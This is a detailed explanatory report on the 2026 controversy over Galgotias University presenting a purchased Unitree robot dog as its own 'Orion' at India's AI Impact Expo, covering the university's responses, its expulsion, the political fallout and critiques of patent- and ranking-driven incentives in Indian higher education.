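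This is the best part of the university's defence, because universities often buy robots for teaching and research. Southampton and Delft both have a Go2. Galgotias University had also shown a bought robot before without trouble. ThePrint's *‘Urban Maxwell’, ministers’ blessings & a Chinese robot meme fest* (2026) reports that it exhibited TEMI, an American company's assistant robot, at an education fair in 2025 and did not publicly claim to have developed it. Its pavilion won the prize for best exhibitor. One fair is not much evidence, but it slightly favours the view that the claim about Orion was a lapse rather than a habit, and it suggests that the university knew how to exhibit someone else's product honestly.

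However, most critics had objected to what Singh said about the robot rather than to the purchase. The university did not explain that it had bought the robot for teaching until after people on X had identified it.

Late that night the university posted a second statement, saying that its staff and students were "deeply pained by the propaganda campaign against our university" and that "spreading negativity" could harm students' morale. In the passages that NDTV's *Propaganda Campaign* quotes, the university did not say who was behind the campaign or which criticisms were false. Some claims about it were false, such as the post claiming that the university said it had spent the whole Rs 350 crore on the robot. But the main accusation came from a recording of the university's own professor.

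### The interviews of 18 February

On Wednesday Singh told PTI, "I take accountability that perhaps I did not communicate properly," according to NDTV's *Misinformation Can't Be Encouraged* (2026). She attributed this to speaking quickly and enthusiastically, but she also blamed her listeners. When another reporter pressed her, she said, "Your six can be my nine," meaning that two people can see the same thing differently. Social media users turned the line into a joke about her.

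Haste would not explain why Neha Singh later gave "developed" a new meaning, though it could explain one badly chosen word in an interview on a noisy show floor. Top Indian News' *Galgotias University Professor Neha Singh Issues Clarification Over Chinese Robot Dog* (2026), from a minor outlet, quotes her as saying she meant "that we would learn and understand it". People do not normally use the word that way. She had also told DD News that the robot "has been" developed, which describes finished work, whereas students had yet to learn about it.

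The same article quotes her as saying that the students had "no contribution to it". She may have meant only the hardware. If she meant the whole robot, her statement weakens the account most favourable to the university, that its students had written software for a purchased robot.

Singh also argued that the maker's branding was still clearly visible on top of the robot. "So, how can we claim that we manufactured it?" she asked in Business Today's *'We didn't even change branding, never claimed it was ours'* (2026). Her colleague Aishwarya Shrivastava made the same point to PTI and asked why the university would "claim such a thing" when the robot was well known and all over the internet.

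This argument has some force on the question of intent, since someone who planned to pass off a Unitree robot as Indian would probably have removed Unitree's name first. But BestMediaInfo reports that the university had labelled the robot "Orion" at its display, so a visitor who looked closely might have seen two names and been confused. Television viewers mostly had to rely on what Singh said. The argument also shows only that the claim would have been foolish to make. That would be a good reason to doubt a rumour that Singh had made it, but Singh was recorded making it.

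Shrivastava went further than Singh. She said that the university had brought the robot to campus for students to explore, as part of its investment in AI, and that "everywhere, we have maintained the same claim". The university began saying this only on Tuesday evening, after the DD News interview.

Singh also told ANI that the robot had been at the expo for two days for "projection", apparently meaning display, and had now gone to a student laboratory. The two days fit Monday and Tuesday, but the expo still had several days to run, so the university may have removed the robot because of the row.

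The registrar, Nitin Kumar Gaur, gave ANI a different explanation: "This is a jumble of two words, develop, and development." He said the university had not developed the robot but had "worked on its development", and that Singh might have confused the two. ANI published this at about 13:32, a few hours before the university apologised.

The distinction doesn't work in ordinary English, because someone who works on a robot's development is helping to develop it. Gaur may have meant that students were doing research with the robot, since he went on to mention an effort to get them to do that. Naming a project, such as a navigation program or a student's dissertation, could have helped his case, but he didn't name one in the remarks that Asianet Newsable and NDTV carry. He also said that if China was making the claim, "then maybe it (robodog) could be bought from China", although the university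 had itself named the Chinese seller the evening before.

### The apology

Alt News reports that the university issued its apology, signed by Gaur, at 5.04 pm on Wednesday. The university apologised "profusely for the confusion" and said that one of its representatives at the pavilion was "ill-informed" and "was not aware of the technical origins of the product". It said she had given false information "in her enthusiasm of being on camera" and had not been authorised to speak to the press. It denied any "institutional intent to misrepresent this innovation".

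The university had now admitted for the first time that Singh's statement was false. This contradicted its denial on Tuesday that anyone had made the claim, and Singh's own account that people had misunderstood her. It was also hard to reconcile with what Gaur had told ANI that afternoon, because not knowing where a robot came from is a different mistake from knowing and choosing the wrong word.

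Singh may well not have known who made the robot. Her background is in business and communications, and The Week's *Was Galgotias professor Neha Singh fired?* (2026) lists an MBA, a commerce degree and an earlier job coaching students in verbal ability. Someone could have told her that a Centre of Excellence was working with the robot, and she could have repeated it inaccurately. However, she did not claim ignorance in the interviews that reporters quoted. If the branding was as obvious as she said, and she was near the robot on both days, it is also harder to see how she could have missed who made it.

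The claim that she was not authorised to speak is weaker. The university had put her on a stand at a trade fair full of reporters, and the Rs 350 crore figure she gave DD News came from the university's own publicity. On Wednesday, at the height of the row, she was still speaking for the university to PTI and ANI. The university may have had an unenforced rule against this, but it apparently brought up the rule only when it needed to explain what she had said.

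The biggest gap in the apology is that it does not address the name Orion. The Week (2026) points out that the university did not name the product it was apologising for. The university had also used the name Orion in its press release, so Singh did not make it up on camera. Many laboratories name robots they buy, which is harmless in itself, but the release also left out the maker. Singh's lack of technical knowledge cannot explain that omission unless she also wrote the release, which nobody has suggested.

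The university also left out Singh's claim about the soccer drone. She may not have been the only person to call the robot "developed". Newslaundry attributes the word to "a representative and a professor", apparently two people, but names neither. If there were two, the university's account of one ill-informed employee is wrong.

This does not prove that the university's management planned to deceive anyone. No report has produced a script or an instruction telling Singh to say that the university had developed the robot. There may be a more ordinary explanation: a marketing team gave a purchased robot an impressive name and left out its maker, and Singh then stated what the publicity had led people to assume. In that case, Singh made the false claim, but the university's publicity had made the mistake easy to make.

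### What happened to Singh

By Thursday 19 February, Singh's LinkedIn profile showed her as "open to work", and rumours spread that she had lost her job. That morning, Republic World wrote in *Galgotias University Prof Neha Singh Resigns, Puts ‘Open To Work’ On LinkedIn* (2026) that she had "reportedly resigned". The LinkedIn setting is poor evidence for this, since employed people can use it too. The Week found no official confirmation that the university had dismissed her or asked her to resign.

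Gaur told ANI the same day that she "is not suspended and has been told to stay", according to NDTV (2026), while the university looked into why the mistake had happened. News outlets then gave very different accounts of what this meant:

- NewsX (2026) understood him to mean that she would remain at the university until the investigation ended.
- The Free Press Journal's *Galgotias Issues Clarification After Neha Singh’s ‘Open To Work’ LinkedIn Status* (2026) has Gaur confirming that she was not suspended but had to step aside from her duties.
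- The Week's *What is Prof Neha Singh's qualification?*, citing the broadcaster TV9, reports that the university sent her on leave, barred her from campus and gave her a show-cause notice, a formal demand that an employee explain her conduct or face discipline.

All three accounts trace back to Gaur. They can be reconciled, because an employer can keep someone on staff and tell her to stay at home during an inquiry without calling this a suspension. Singh was therefore probably still employed but not working. The ban from campus is the least certain detail, since it depends on The Week's account of a TV9 report and fits poorly with "told to stay".

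Many people online accused the university of making her a scapegoat. Manisha Kadyan, an X user quoted by The Week, wrote that the university had "provided her the script" and was now "throwing her under the bus". Another user argued that such a big decision must have come from the leadership. In a note on the apology, a user described the name Orion as "a strategic decision taken by university" and accused the university of shifting the blame to an "innocent and tech illiterate faculty member".

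The critics had a good case about the name and the press release. They had no evidence for the script, and calling Singh "innocent" goes too far, because she made a false statement on national television and then denied making it. It is also unclear how junior she was, since Alt News calls her an assistant professor while The Week describes her as a head of department since November 2023. But even a head of department in communications would not normally be responsible for a robotics exhibit, and the university did not publicly name anyone who was.

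Gaur's own remarks lend the charge some support. He told ANI that the inquiry would establish why the mistake had been made, but he had already decided whose fault it was, saying that "the entire university shouldn't be questioned because of one person's wrongdoing". He was also in a poor position to judge, because he had defended her wording on Wednesday afternoon and, a few hours later, signed the apology that blamed her.

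The university does not appear to have published any findings, and it is unclear who conducted the inquiry or whether they finished it. NewsX's *Where Is Neha Singh Now, Viral Galgotias University Professor Who Grabbed Attention* (2026), published on 5 March, found no reports of where Singh was. Punjab Kesari's *Galgotias University continues to face heavy backlash over ads after 'dog-robot' row* (2026) describes full-page newspaper advertisements in April in which the university claimed global recognition. One X user responded to a picture of a university event by asking whether it was "made by China, I mean by Galgotias University".

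## Removal from the expo and the dispute over responsibility

The IT ministry ordered Galgotias University to leave the expo on Wednesday 18 February, and its staff had gone by about 5 pm. Opposition parties then asked how the university had got in and why nobody had checked what it was showing.

### The order and the departure

ThePrint's *Galgotias University asked to vacate AI Summit pavilion after Chinese robodog row* (2026) reports that senior ministry officials confirmed the order early that day. The people on the stand said they hadn't heard about it. Neha Singh told reporters that only the media had heard what the government said, and that "as a university, we are standing tall", according to Lokmat Times' *RJD demands "Cases of treason" against Galgotias University following "Chinese" RoboDog row* (2026). The registrar, Nitin Kumar Gaur, said he had received no official communication.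 This may have been true, since officials could have briefed the press before contacting the university.

The stand then lost power. Business Today's *'Plagiarism cannot be encouraged'* (2026) states as fact that the organisers cut it, while ThePrint and others wrote that they "reportedly" did. A security guard quoted in The Statesman's *Power disconnected at Galgotias University stall after China-made robodog row* thought the lights "might have been switched off by the electricity department", but he knew only what his supervisor had told him about the closure. The timing suggests that the cut was deliberate. According to The Tribune's *Galgotias made to exit AI summit over robodog*, a university official had just assured the newspaper's reporter that the matter was settled when the power went off, and staff and students walked out soon after. Nair's *India AI Summit* (2026) reported at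 4 pm that officials had also put up barricades in front of the stand.

The university had little choice but to leave, as its stand had no electricity and a barricade in front of it. In that afternoon's apology, it described its departure as voluntary. Scroll's *The controversy that led to Galgotias University being asked to vacate* (2026) quotes the apology: "Understanding the organisers sentiment, we have vacated the premises."

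Neha Singh told ANI that the robot had already gone back to a student laboratory. If so, the order mainly removed the university's other exhibits, including the student apps and start-ups that DD News had filmed.

### The reasons officials gave

Krishnan, the IT secretary, told reporters that exhibits should reflect "genuine and actual work" and that the government could not encourage plagiarism or misinformation. He then said, "I'm not getting into whether they are right or wrong."

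These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the government treated the university as a plagiarist, it had already decided that the university did something wrong. Business Today took Krishnan to mean that he was not giving a technical verdict on the robot. By then no technical verdict was needed, because the university had admitted the evening before that the robot came from Unitree, and Neha Singh's claim was on video.

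Krishnan may simply have wanted to end the row quickly. Removing an exhibitor for causing controversy requires no inquiry, and a formal finding that the claim was false would have drawn attention to the ministry's own repost of it.

Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission and is a senior official at the ministry, put it more bluntly. "They misled. The whole world is here," he said in Tabla's *Government Warns Against Misinformation After Galgotias Robodog Row at AI Summit* (2026). He also said the row should not overshadow other exhibitors' efforts, according to The Pioneer's *Robot dog claim at AI summit triggers storm*. Two officials who spoke anonymously to Roy called the incident an embarrassment for India.

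The Statesman's *Galgotias University robodog row fallout* reports that the government also told the remaining exhibitors not to display items that weren't theirs. Officials presumably meant that exhibitors should not take credit for other people's products. A literal ban would have covered Wipro's robot, and perhaps any Indian program running on a foreign machine, but Wipro kept its stand.

### How exhibitors got a place

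The fullest official account of admissions is a written answer to question 3203 in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, on 11 March. The answer is in Hindi and appears in the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *प्रदर्शनियों में भाग लेने वालों के लिए दिशानिर्देश* (2026), a title that means "Guidelines for participants in exhibitions". An MP had asked five things:

- whether exhibitors had to follow any guidelines on what they claimed about their products
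- what criteria participants had to meet
- whether the ministry had verified claims of innovation, and how
- on what basis it had chosen the private university
- how the government had tried to popularise the university's fake claim as an Indian achievement

L. Murugan, a junior minister, gave a single answer to all five questions. He said the organisers had invited expressions of interest from companies, start-ups, government bodies, universities and others, and had given out space first come, first served, within the limits of the hall and the expo's approved framework. He said exhibitors were responsible for what they displayed, for the claims they made and for obeying the law. He did not describe any check on claims of innovation, which the MP had asked about in the third question.

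Murugan denied that the government had tried to popularise any misleading claim and said it had acted promptly against the exhibitor. But the IT ministry had posted a segment of the DD News report to its followers, which popularised the claim whatever the ministry intended. The denial is therefore defensible only if "tried" means that officials knew the claim was false.

The organisers could reject applicants even though places were first come, first served. The India AI Impact Expo's website told would-be exhibitors that its team would review their submissions. The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Expo 2026* adds that applicants would get an email confirming their place before they received details of booths and costs. Neither gives the criteria for the review. The organisers may have checked only that an applicant was a real organisation with some connection to AI.

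A state technical university in Lucknow selected some of the exhibitors. It had its own pavilion and offered free places to start-ups from its affiliated colleges. In *Call for Nominations of AI-Based Startups for Exhibition*, its vice-chancellor, Pandey (2026), limited each college to two nominations, preferred start-ups with working prototypes and promised that a "competent team" would screen the nominations. Galgotias University booked its own stand, so no host institution screened it.

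The size of that stand caused a second, smaller row. Galgotias University had 155 square metres in Hall 6, according to The Tribune's *Bigger than IITs’, Galgotias’ stall raises eyebrows days after exit* (2026). The newspaper compared this with the space given to four of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's best-known public engineering schools, and to a research foundation linked to a fifth.

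| Exhibitor | Space (square metres) |
|---|---|
| Galgotias University | 155 |
| IIT Bombay | 35 |
| IIT Madras | 35 |
| IIT Kharagpur | 24 |
| IIT Gandhinagar | 18 |
| Airawat Research Foundation (IIT Kanpur) | 18 |
| The five public institutions together | 130 |

The Tribune found no sign of a subsidy or a special price, although these figures look like favouritism. Every exhibitor paid Rs 9,000 per square metre, so the university's stand cost about Rs 14 lakh before tax and fittings, or roughly five to seven times the reported Indian price of the robot. Officials said that those who booked early got the space they wanted and later applicants shared what remained. Critics replied that this favours institutions that can approve spending quickly over large public ones. Their complaint is reasonable, but showing that anyone bent the rule for Galgotias University would require evidence of what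 the IITs had asked for, and when.

### Whether the organisers should have checked

Krishnan defended the lack of checks, telling reporters that certification is for products meant for sale or public distribution, not for exhibits. Business Today reported that he thought it fair to assume exhibitors understood their own products, and that he argued people would accuse the government of stifling innovation if it had to certify exhibits too. Asianet Newsable reported that he acknowledged the authorities do not verify how each display was developed.

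Unnamed experts in The Statesman's *How to avoid ‘Orion’-type controversy in future* (2026) called for certification, independent vetting bodies and clear penalties for misrepresentation. They also said that institutions using off-the-shelf hardware should state where it came from. Lokmat Times' *'Major lapse': Chirag Paswan assures govt action* (2026) reports that MPs from Shiv Sena (UBT), an opposition party, demanded penalties against the university and questioned the organisers' role.

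Krishnan was right about full certification. The government later said there were more than 900 participants, and many were showing prototypes. Engineers would have needed months to establish who had developed what, and the delay would have hurt small start-ups most. But his argument does not rule out simpler checks.

The expo's organisers could easily have collected a signed statement of origin from each exhibitor, naming the maker of any hardware on its stand and describing what the exhibitor had added. The exhibitors' manual, which Pandey circulated, came from Software Technology Parks of India, the body that ran the expo for the IT ministry. It already required exhibitors to supply "full details in writing" of any working exhibit with moving parts, lasers or other dangers. A Go2 has twelve motors and a laser scanner, so the university should have described the robot to the organisers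 anyway for safety reasons, and they could have asked on the same form who made it.

The university would probably have answered truthfully, since it named Unitree on X within hours of being challenged. The form would probably also have reached someone who knew about the purchase. Staff running the ministry's X account could then have looked up the robot before posting the video, and DD News could have asked to see the statement.

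A declaration form would have simplified the aftermath, though it could not have stopped Neha Singh from saying "developed" on camera. Krishnan could have removed the university for contradicting its own declaration, without having to avoid the question of right and wrong. If the university had lied on the form, blaming one "ill-informed" representative would have been much harder.

Such statements would work less well for software. The experts in The Statesman noted that many Indian start-ups rely on foreign language models. A company that adapts one for Indian farmers has done real work, and the organisers would have to decide how much it should declare about the original model. An exhibitor could also obscure a product's origin with a phrase such as "systems integration", which the university had used in its press release. The check best suits hardware that someone has bought and renamed,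 as happened with Orion.

The manual already allowed the organisers to seal the booth of an exhibitor that broke the rules. The builder of a stand this size also had to lodge a refundable deposit of Rs 75,000, which it could lose for a breach. But the manual's rules for taking part and for demonstrating exhibits cover matters such as payment, noise and safety, and do not require exhibitors to credit a product's maker. Krishnan said that exhibitors had to follow a "set code" but did not point to a written one. A clause made the organisers' decision final wherever the manual was ambiguous, and that may have given them enough authority for the removal.

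### The opposition's case against the government

Congress, the main opposition party, blamed the government from the first day. It posted on X that Modi's government had "made a laughing stock of India globally" and accused Vaishnaw, the IT minister, of promoting Chinese robots. Rahul Gandhi, who leads the opposition in the Lok Sabha, called the summit a "disorganised PR spectacle" with "Chinese products showcased". Another Congress leader, Pawan Khera, called it a "cheap China Bazaar", according to LatestLY (2026).

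Khera also coined the name "Galgotia Government" for the administration, which he said had nourished only universities of that kind. According to The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit turns political flashpoint as Congress targets Centre* (2026), he credited India's standing to institutions built under Congress governments and listed the universities where Indian-born chief executives had studied. One of his examples was Osmania University, which the ruler of Hyderabad founded in 1918, decades before Congress governed India.

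Mahua Moitra, an MP from the Trinamool Congress, a separate party from Gandhi's, focused on the minister's deleted post. "Deleting tweets doesn't change reality," she wrote to Vaishnaw in a post reproduced by Alt News. She told him to resign and suggested that he join the university as "Professor of Spin". Her criticism was stronger than Gandhi's because Vaishnaw was responsible for what he posted, while the government could say that it was not responsible for every product on show.

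Some attacks went well beyond the evidence. The Rashtriya Janata Dal, a party based in Bihar, called for treason charges and alleged that Vaishnaw and Neha Singh had colluded with the university's owner and the DD News reporter. It offered no proof in the post that Lokmat Times quotes, and it repeated the false story that the university had valued the robot at Rs 350 crore.

In Uttar Pradesh, the university's home state, the Samajwadi Party raised the matter in the legislative assembly on 19 February. One of its members, Pankaj Malik, said the state should cancel the university's recognition if an inquiry found it at fault. Another, Sachin Yadav, called it "a failure on the part of the government" if nobody had checked the robot. Ahmed (2026), in *Samajwadi Party calls Galgotias University’s robot dog display ‘mockery of UP’*, reports that the Speaker refused a formal discussion because the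 central government had held the summit in Delhi, although the deputy speaker later let members talk about it. The Speaker's reason applies more clearly to the expo than to the recognition of a university in Uttar Pradesh.

### The university's ties to the BJP

John Brittas, the Communist MP who had criticised Vaishnaw's post, argued that the university enjoyed the "patronage and support" of leaders of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). He named two who had attended its events and said it was "no surprise" that the university often used the slogan "Viksit Bharat". On 21 February, Jairam Ramesh of Congress demanded an investigation into how the university had got into the summit and claimed that two ministers were its patrons, according to The Federal's *Congress uses robodog row to target govt*.

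There is plenty of evidence that the university's owners sought out the BJP and that its leaders responded. Goyal collected much of it from the university's own publicity:

- Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat, presented the university with an award for academic excellence in 2014.
- The chancellor, Suneel Galgotia, and his son Dhruv, the chief executive, received invitations to a swearing-in ceremony for Modi as prime minister.
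- Sambit Patra, a BJP spokesperson, appeared at a convocation, and the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, gave the main speech at a workshop that the university co-hosted in August 2025.
- Mohan Bhagwat, head of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation to which the BJP is closely tied, visited the university's pavilion at an education event in November 2024.

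Suneel Galgotia, one of the owners, declared the university "fully committed" to Modi's vision of India as a teacher to the world. The university also announced an arts centre named after Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the BJP's first prime minister. Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, publicly praised the university some months before the summit.

Students from the university had also become involved in party politics during the 2024 general election, when a group of them marched to the Congress headquarters in Delhi to protest against an inheritance tax and redistribution of wealth, which they said Congress planned. When a television reporter asked what they were protesting about, several could not explain or even read their placards. Dhruv Galgotia had shared pictures of the march before video of the interviews was widely mocked, according to The News Minute's *Video of protest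 by Galgotias University students has internet in splits*. So had Amit Malviya, who runs the BJP's social media operation, according to *JNU vs Galgotias* (Prabal, 2024). The university denied any role, but someone described as a student claimed that participants had been "forced" to take part, according to *'Student' says 'forced' to protest against Congress, 'urban maxwell'* (Parthiban, 2024). Dhruv Galgotia's pictures show that he approved of the march, but not that he organised it.

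None of this shows that the BJP got the university into the expo. Anyone could apply, the university seems to have paid the full price, and the ministry removed it a day after the interview. Ministers visit many private universities, and private universities have good reasons to flatter whoever is in power. Ramesh's taunt about which chief minister had given the university "a special award" also suggests more than the facts support, since Modi presented the award at the DQ Cybermedia awards in Delhi.

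Despite these ties, the owners have been in dispute with the state. Goyal describes a long fight between the society behind the university and a development authority of the Uttar Pradesh government. The authority wanted about Rs 12 crore from the society towards extra compensation for farmers whose land the authority had acquired. It took the case to the Supreme Court and won there in 2022, when Adityanath was already chief minister. Litigation over the sums continues.

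The ties could still have mattered indirectly, because officials and state journalists may be slower to question an institution that ministers have praised. That would fit the uncritical DD News report, but no one has produced evidence that the reporter or the ministry's staff had the university's connections in mind.

### The government's replies

Vaishnaw's assurance that the government had acted against any wrongdoing answered the complaint about the university but not Moitra's complaint about him.

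Chirag Paswan, a minister from a party allied with the BJP, made the harshest criticism from the government's side. He called the display a "major lapse" and said Neha Singh had been "trying to play with words". He also said the affair had created a wrong impression "in front of the whole world". The opposition had made a similar complaint, but Paswan blamed only the university. He said the government would decide on further action after the summit.

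The BJP's spokespeople criticised Congress. Srivastava reports in *BJP Hits Back at Rahul Gandhi Over AI Summit Remarks* that Gaurav Bhatia said people without intelligence should not post "ready-made tweets" about artificial intelligence, and accused Gandhi of trying to tarnish India's image whenever the world praised it. Pradeep Bhandari made a better argument in Asianet Newsable, where he accused Congress of "illicit generalisation by looking at one incident" and pointed to the huge attendance. One stand among hundreds is poor evidence about a whole summit. But Bhandari also said that only people who are "against India" could think this way, and he did not explain why the ministry had publicised the incident.

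On 20 February, ten members of Congress's youth wing gave the BJP an easier subject than the robot dog by staging a shirtless protest inside the summit venue against Modi and a trade deal with the United States. Some people in Congress told The Federal that the government had been on the defensive and that the protesters should have chosen another place. The BJP was still using the protest on 10 March, when Sambit Patra accused Gandhi of designing it, according to News On AIR's *BJP accuses Congress leader Rahul Gandhi of orchestrating actions* (2026).

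### Whether any further penalty followed

On 27 March Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, gave a written reply in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house. Rediff's *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo* (2026) quotes him as saying that the university "made a misleading statement about a robotic product" and that "following this, they were removed". Krishnan had declined to say this in February, but it was now the ministry's official account. It also contradicts the university's claim that it left the expo out of consideration for the organisers.

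The only action Prasada named was removal, and Murugan had mentioned only prompt action, so the post-summit decision Paswan promised does not seem to have happened. There is no sign that Uttar Pradesh withdrew the university's recognition. Neither minister announced a code for future exhibitors or a requirement to state a product's origin, and the "set code" Krishnan spoke of does not seem to have become a published rule.

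In November 2026 the university hosted the National Robotics Championship on its campus for student teams from across India. A former director general at the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the state's weapons research agency, opened the event. *India Needs Engineers Who Build Advanced Systems, Not Just Use Them* (2026), a press release carried by Odisha Diary, takes its headline from Dhruv Galgotia's message to the competitors.

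## What critics said about Indian universities

Indian commentators soon shifted their criticism from the robot to the university system. Some blamed start-up hype, and others blamed privatisation or a tolerance of cheating. The best-supported complaint was that universities rank and advertise themselves using figures, several of which they can raise without discovering or building anything.

### Explanations for the affair

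The Tribune column *Robot dog debacle raises tough questions*, written during the summit, blamed an overemphasis on start-ups for the "tall or fake claims" that institutions make. By this reasoning, a university under pressure to produce inventions and companies will want to show some even if it has none.

In The Wire's *Galgotias University and the Robotic Race for Productive Research*, Saikat Majumdar, who writes books on higher education, argued that universities were pushing aside basic science in favour of things they could quickly patent and sell. Private universities in India are formally non-profit, but he wrote that the line between philanthropy and profit had blurred, and that the affair revealed "the imagination of the university as a for-profit shop".

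His own examples complicate the first part of this argument. He praises China's "practical PhD", which at least 11 engineers have earned since September 2025 for work such as new welding techniques and a marine fire-fighting system. So pursuing products can work, at least alongside basic research, as Majumdar wants. Galgotias University's problem was presenting a product someone else had made.

Sanjay K. Jha, also writing in The Wire, coined the phrase "Galgotias syndrome" for a habit of exaggerating innovations, putting appearances and political loyalty ahead of research, and renaming imported technology under pressure to show Indian excellence. The renaming fits Orion exactly. The political part is harder to establish, because an impressive name for a purchased robot is useful advertising under any government. S. N. Sahu nevertheless made politics the centre of his argument in The Wire's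 *The Galgotias University Fiasco Shows How Political Conformity Kills Creativity*.

Sandeep Pandey made the most sweeping criticism, on the website Counterview. He blamed the affair on institutionalised cheating, routine plagiarism, rote learning and privatisation. Privatisation, he said, had created many substandard institutions that chase profit by corrupt means. He expected little reform because too many people benefit from the system. The connection to exam cheating, which set off large student protests in India in 2026, is loose, because a professor and a publicity office, not students, were responsible for what the public heard about Orion.

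Several critics shared Pandey's view of privatisation. The Wire's *Galgotias University incident only a symptom of neoliberal commodification of education* links the affair to the national education policy of 2020 and the marketing of universities. But anyone who blames private universities for low standards still has to explain where their students should have gone, since the state did not create enough places. According to Times Higher Education's *Private universities give India's young people a second chance*, student numbers rose from 27.5 million in 2010 to 44.6 million in 2025, and private universities took in many students whom public ones could not.

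### How a university can collect patents

The Indian Patent Office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, or sooner if the applicant asks. An examiner decides separately, often years later, whether the invention is new and useful, so publication doesn't show that it is either.

The education ministry nevertheless gives universities credit for publication in its official ranking, the National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF). Kartikeya Srivastava (2026), in *The Illusion of Innovation*, quotes the formula:

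marks for published patents = 5 × f(PP)

PP is the number of patents published over the previous three years, and f converts that number into a score. Granted patents earn separate marks. A university can therefore ask its staff to write up ideas, file patent applications in bulk and collect the publication marks once the Patent Office publishes them. If an examiner later refuses an application, the refusal usually comes too late to affect those marks.

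Universities can also use the filings in advertising. In *Galgotias University Rises to the Top*, a February 2024 press release published by ThePrint, the university celebrated third place among India's "Academic Patent Innovators" for filing 1,089 applications, or about three a day. *4 private universities ahead of all IITs together in patent applications* (Chettri, 2024) took the rankings from the Patent Office's annual report for 2022–23. Lovely Professional University in Punjab came first with 1,387 applications, while all the IITs together filed 803.

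The press release described the patents as "filed", but a post on the website of DAIICT, a technology university in Gujarat, complains that many universities equate filed patents with granted ones on their public profiles. The writer says universities rush to file because they want better scores from accreditation bodies and from QS, a British ranking company.

Very few of Galgotias University's patent applications have been granted. In *Galgotias University*, Qazi (2026) reports searching the Patent Office's public records three days after the DD News interview and finding 2,297 published applications and 24 grants.

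| Institution | Applications published | Patents granted | Grants as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| IITs (combined) | 10,660 | 6,675 | 63% |
| Lovely Professional University | 7,500 | 219 | 3% |
| Saveetha Institute | 4,830 | 36 | 0.7% |
| Jain University | 3,264 | 30 | 0.9% |
| Galgotias University | 2,297 | 24 | 1% |
| Siksha 'O' Anusandhan | 1,004 | 59 | 6% |

Other counts differ. Goyal reports the university's own claim of 2,430 applications filed between 2017 and 2024, close to the roughly 2,550 that IIT Madras has filed since 1975. The Bridge Chronicle's *More Than a Meme*, citing the Times of India, gives 2,233 filed and only two granted. Qazi's figures are probably the best available because he took them from the official database, though he warns that variant spellings of a university's name could make them slightly inaccurate.

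Qazi calls the last column a success rate, but it counts every undecided application as a failure, which is unfair to the newer universities. Nearly half of Galgotias University's applications date from 2022–23, and an Indian application can take six years to reach a decision, so the university will probably receive more grants. The IITs have had decades to get theirs. A fairer measure would divide grants by the number of applications that examiners have already decided. The gap would probably shrink, but it is so wide that it is unlikely to disappear.

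### Two of the university's applications

Kartikeya Srivastava, a law student who has worked as a patent research analyst, read two of the university's applications closely. The first was for an anti-inflammatory ointment that combined the painkiller etoricoxib with basil extract, aloe vera and other ingredients. The university filed it in 2019 and cut its claims from ten to three as objections came in. The Patent Office refused it on 13 February 2026, four days before Neha Singh introduced Orion to DD News. The examiner reasoned that both the drug and the basil were already known to reduce inflammation, so anyone would expect the combination to do the same. The university had also failed to compare its ointment with the most similar earlier ones.

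The second application was for a pen with sensors that measure the writer's temperature, blood oxygen and other signs of health, and send the readings to a phone. The university filed it in March 2024 and received a patent in December 2025. Srivastava says it took him only a few minutes on free databases to find an earlier Samsung application for a stylus that did almost the same thing. He says the university's pen differs in that it stores readings temporarily and shows alerts on the pen itself. He thinks both features would be obvious to an engineer.

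He may be right, but no court or patent official has ruled on his comparison, and two applications are a tiny sample of more than 2,000. He says a ruling is unlikely because a challenge takes time and money, and nobody has much reason to fight a patent that the university will probably never enforce. The university can still count the pen as an invention in its publicity.

Srivastava takes seriously the objection that even a rush to file patents is progress, because Indian universities once ignored patents altogether. He replies that the rush is overloading the Patent Office, which makes weak patents easier to get. Both points may be true. The ministry could keep some of the benefit and remove much of the problem by giving marks only for granted patents.

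### Papers, accreditation and named centres

Citations can mislead in the same way. Times Higher Education, a British magazine that ranks universities, bases its "research quality" score mainly on how often other papers cite a university's work. Hindustan Times' *Galgotias outscores IISc on THE's 'research quality' metric, raising questions* (2026) reported in October that Galgotias University scored higher on this measure than the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, one of the country's leading research institutions.

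This fit a pattern people had noticed before the summit. In January, Chaudhary (2026) wrote in *Are India’s private universities hacking global rankings?* that newer institutions were beating IISc and the IITs on research quality. IISc still ranked first in India overall, but lesser-known institutions such as Saveetha, in Chennai, came next.

A university can improve its citation figures without improving its research. It can pay staff a bonus for each paper to encourage them to publish more, and they can then cite one another. The ranking formula counts the extra citations as a sign of influence. *Rankings have failed in India* (2026), from DORA, a group that campaigns for better ways of judging research, lists large Indian institutions where at least 15% of citations were self-citations in two or more years. Saveetha led the country in both institutional self-citation and retractions, according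 to DORA, and dismissed the criticism as inconsequential.

Galgotias University's high score isn't proof of manipulation, because a few heavily cited papers may have raised its average. The robot dog affair doesn't seem to have hurt the university's standing. Times Higher Education's *Galgotias University* puts it in the 1001–1200 band for 2027, up from 1201–1500 the year before.

News Arena's *Galgotias row exposes deeper rot in academic research* (2026) describes paper mills, businesses that write studies, often with invented data, and sell authorship of them. One Indian company reportedly charged $250–500 per publication and was involved in more than 4,000.

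But India's retraction rate is not exceptional in News Arena's figures, which show about 15 retractions per 10,000 papers for India and 23.5 for China. The figures also weaken the argument that private universities are especially at fault. Colleges affiliated to Anna University, a public institution, had 161 papers retracted in 2025, although many of those colleges are private. The education ministry has begun to respond by deducting marks for retractions in its ranking, starting in 2025.

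The National Assessment and Accreditation Council, which grades Indian universities and should provide an independent check on them, gave Galgotias University an A+. According to Times Higher Education's *India's universities must address growing credibility problems*, the council dismissed about 900 of its roughly 5,000 assessors, amid speculation that many had made unfair assessments, but did not withdraw the grades they had awarded. Students choosing a university therefore can't tell which grades to trust, though there is no evidence that any of the dismissed assessors graded Galgotias University.

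Centres of Excellence are probably the easiest of these things to acquire. Herald Globe's *Global EDVentures 2026 winners felicitated at Galgotias University*, an advertorial from June, lists centres and collaborations with Cisco, IBM, Salesforce and other companies. A company might provide course materials, software or equipment, while the university provides a room and students. Students can learn useful skills there without anyone doing research, but when someone says on television that a product was "developed by the centres of excellence", it sounds like the work of a research laboratory.

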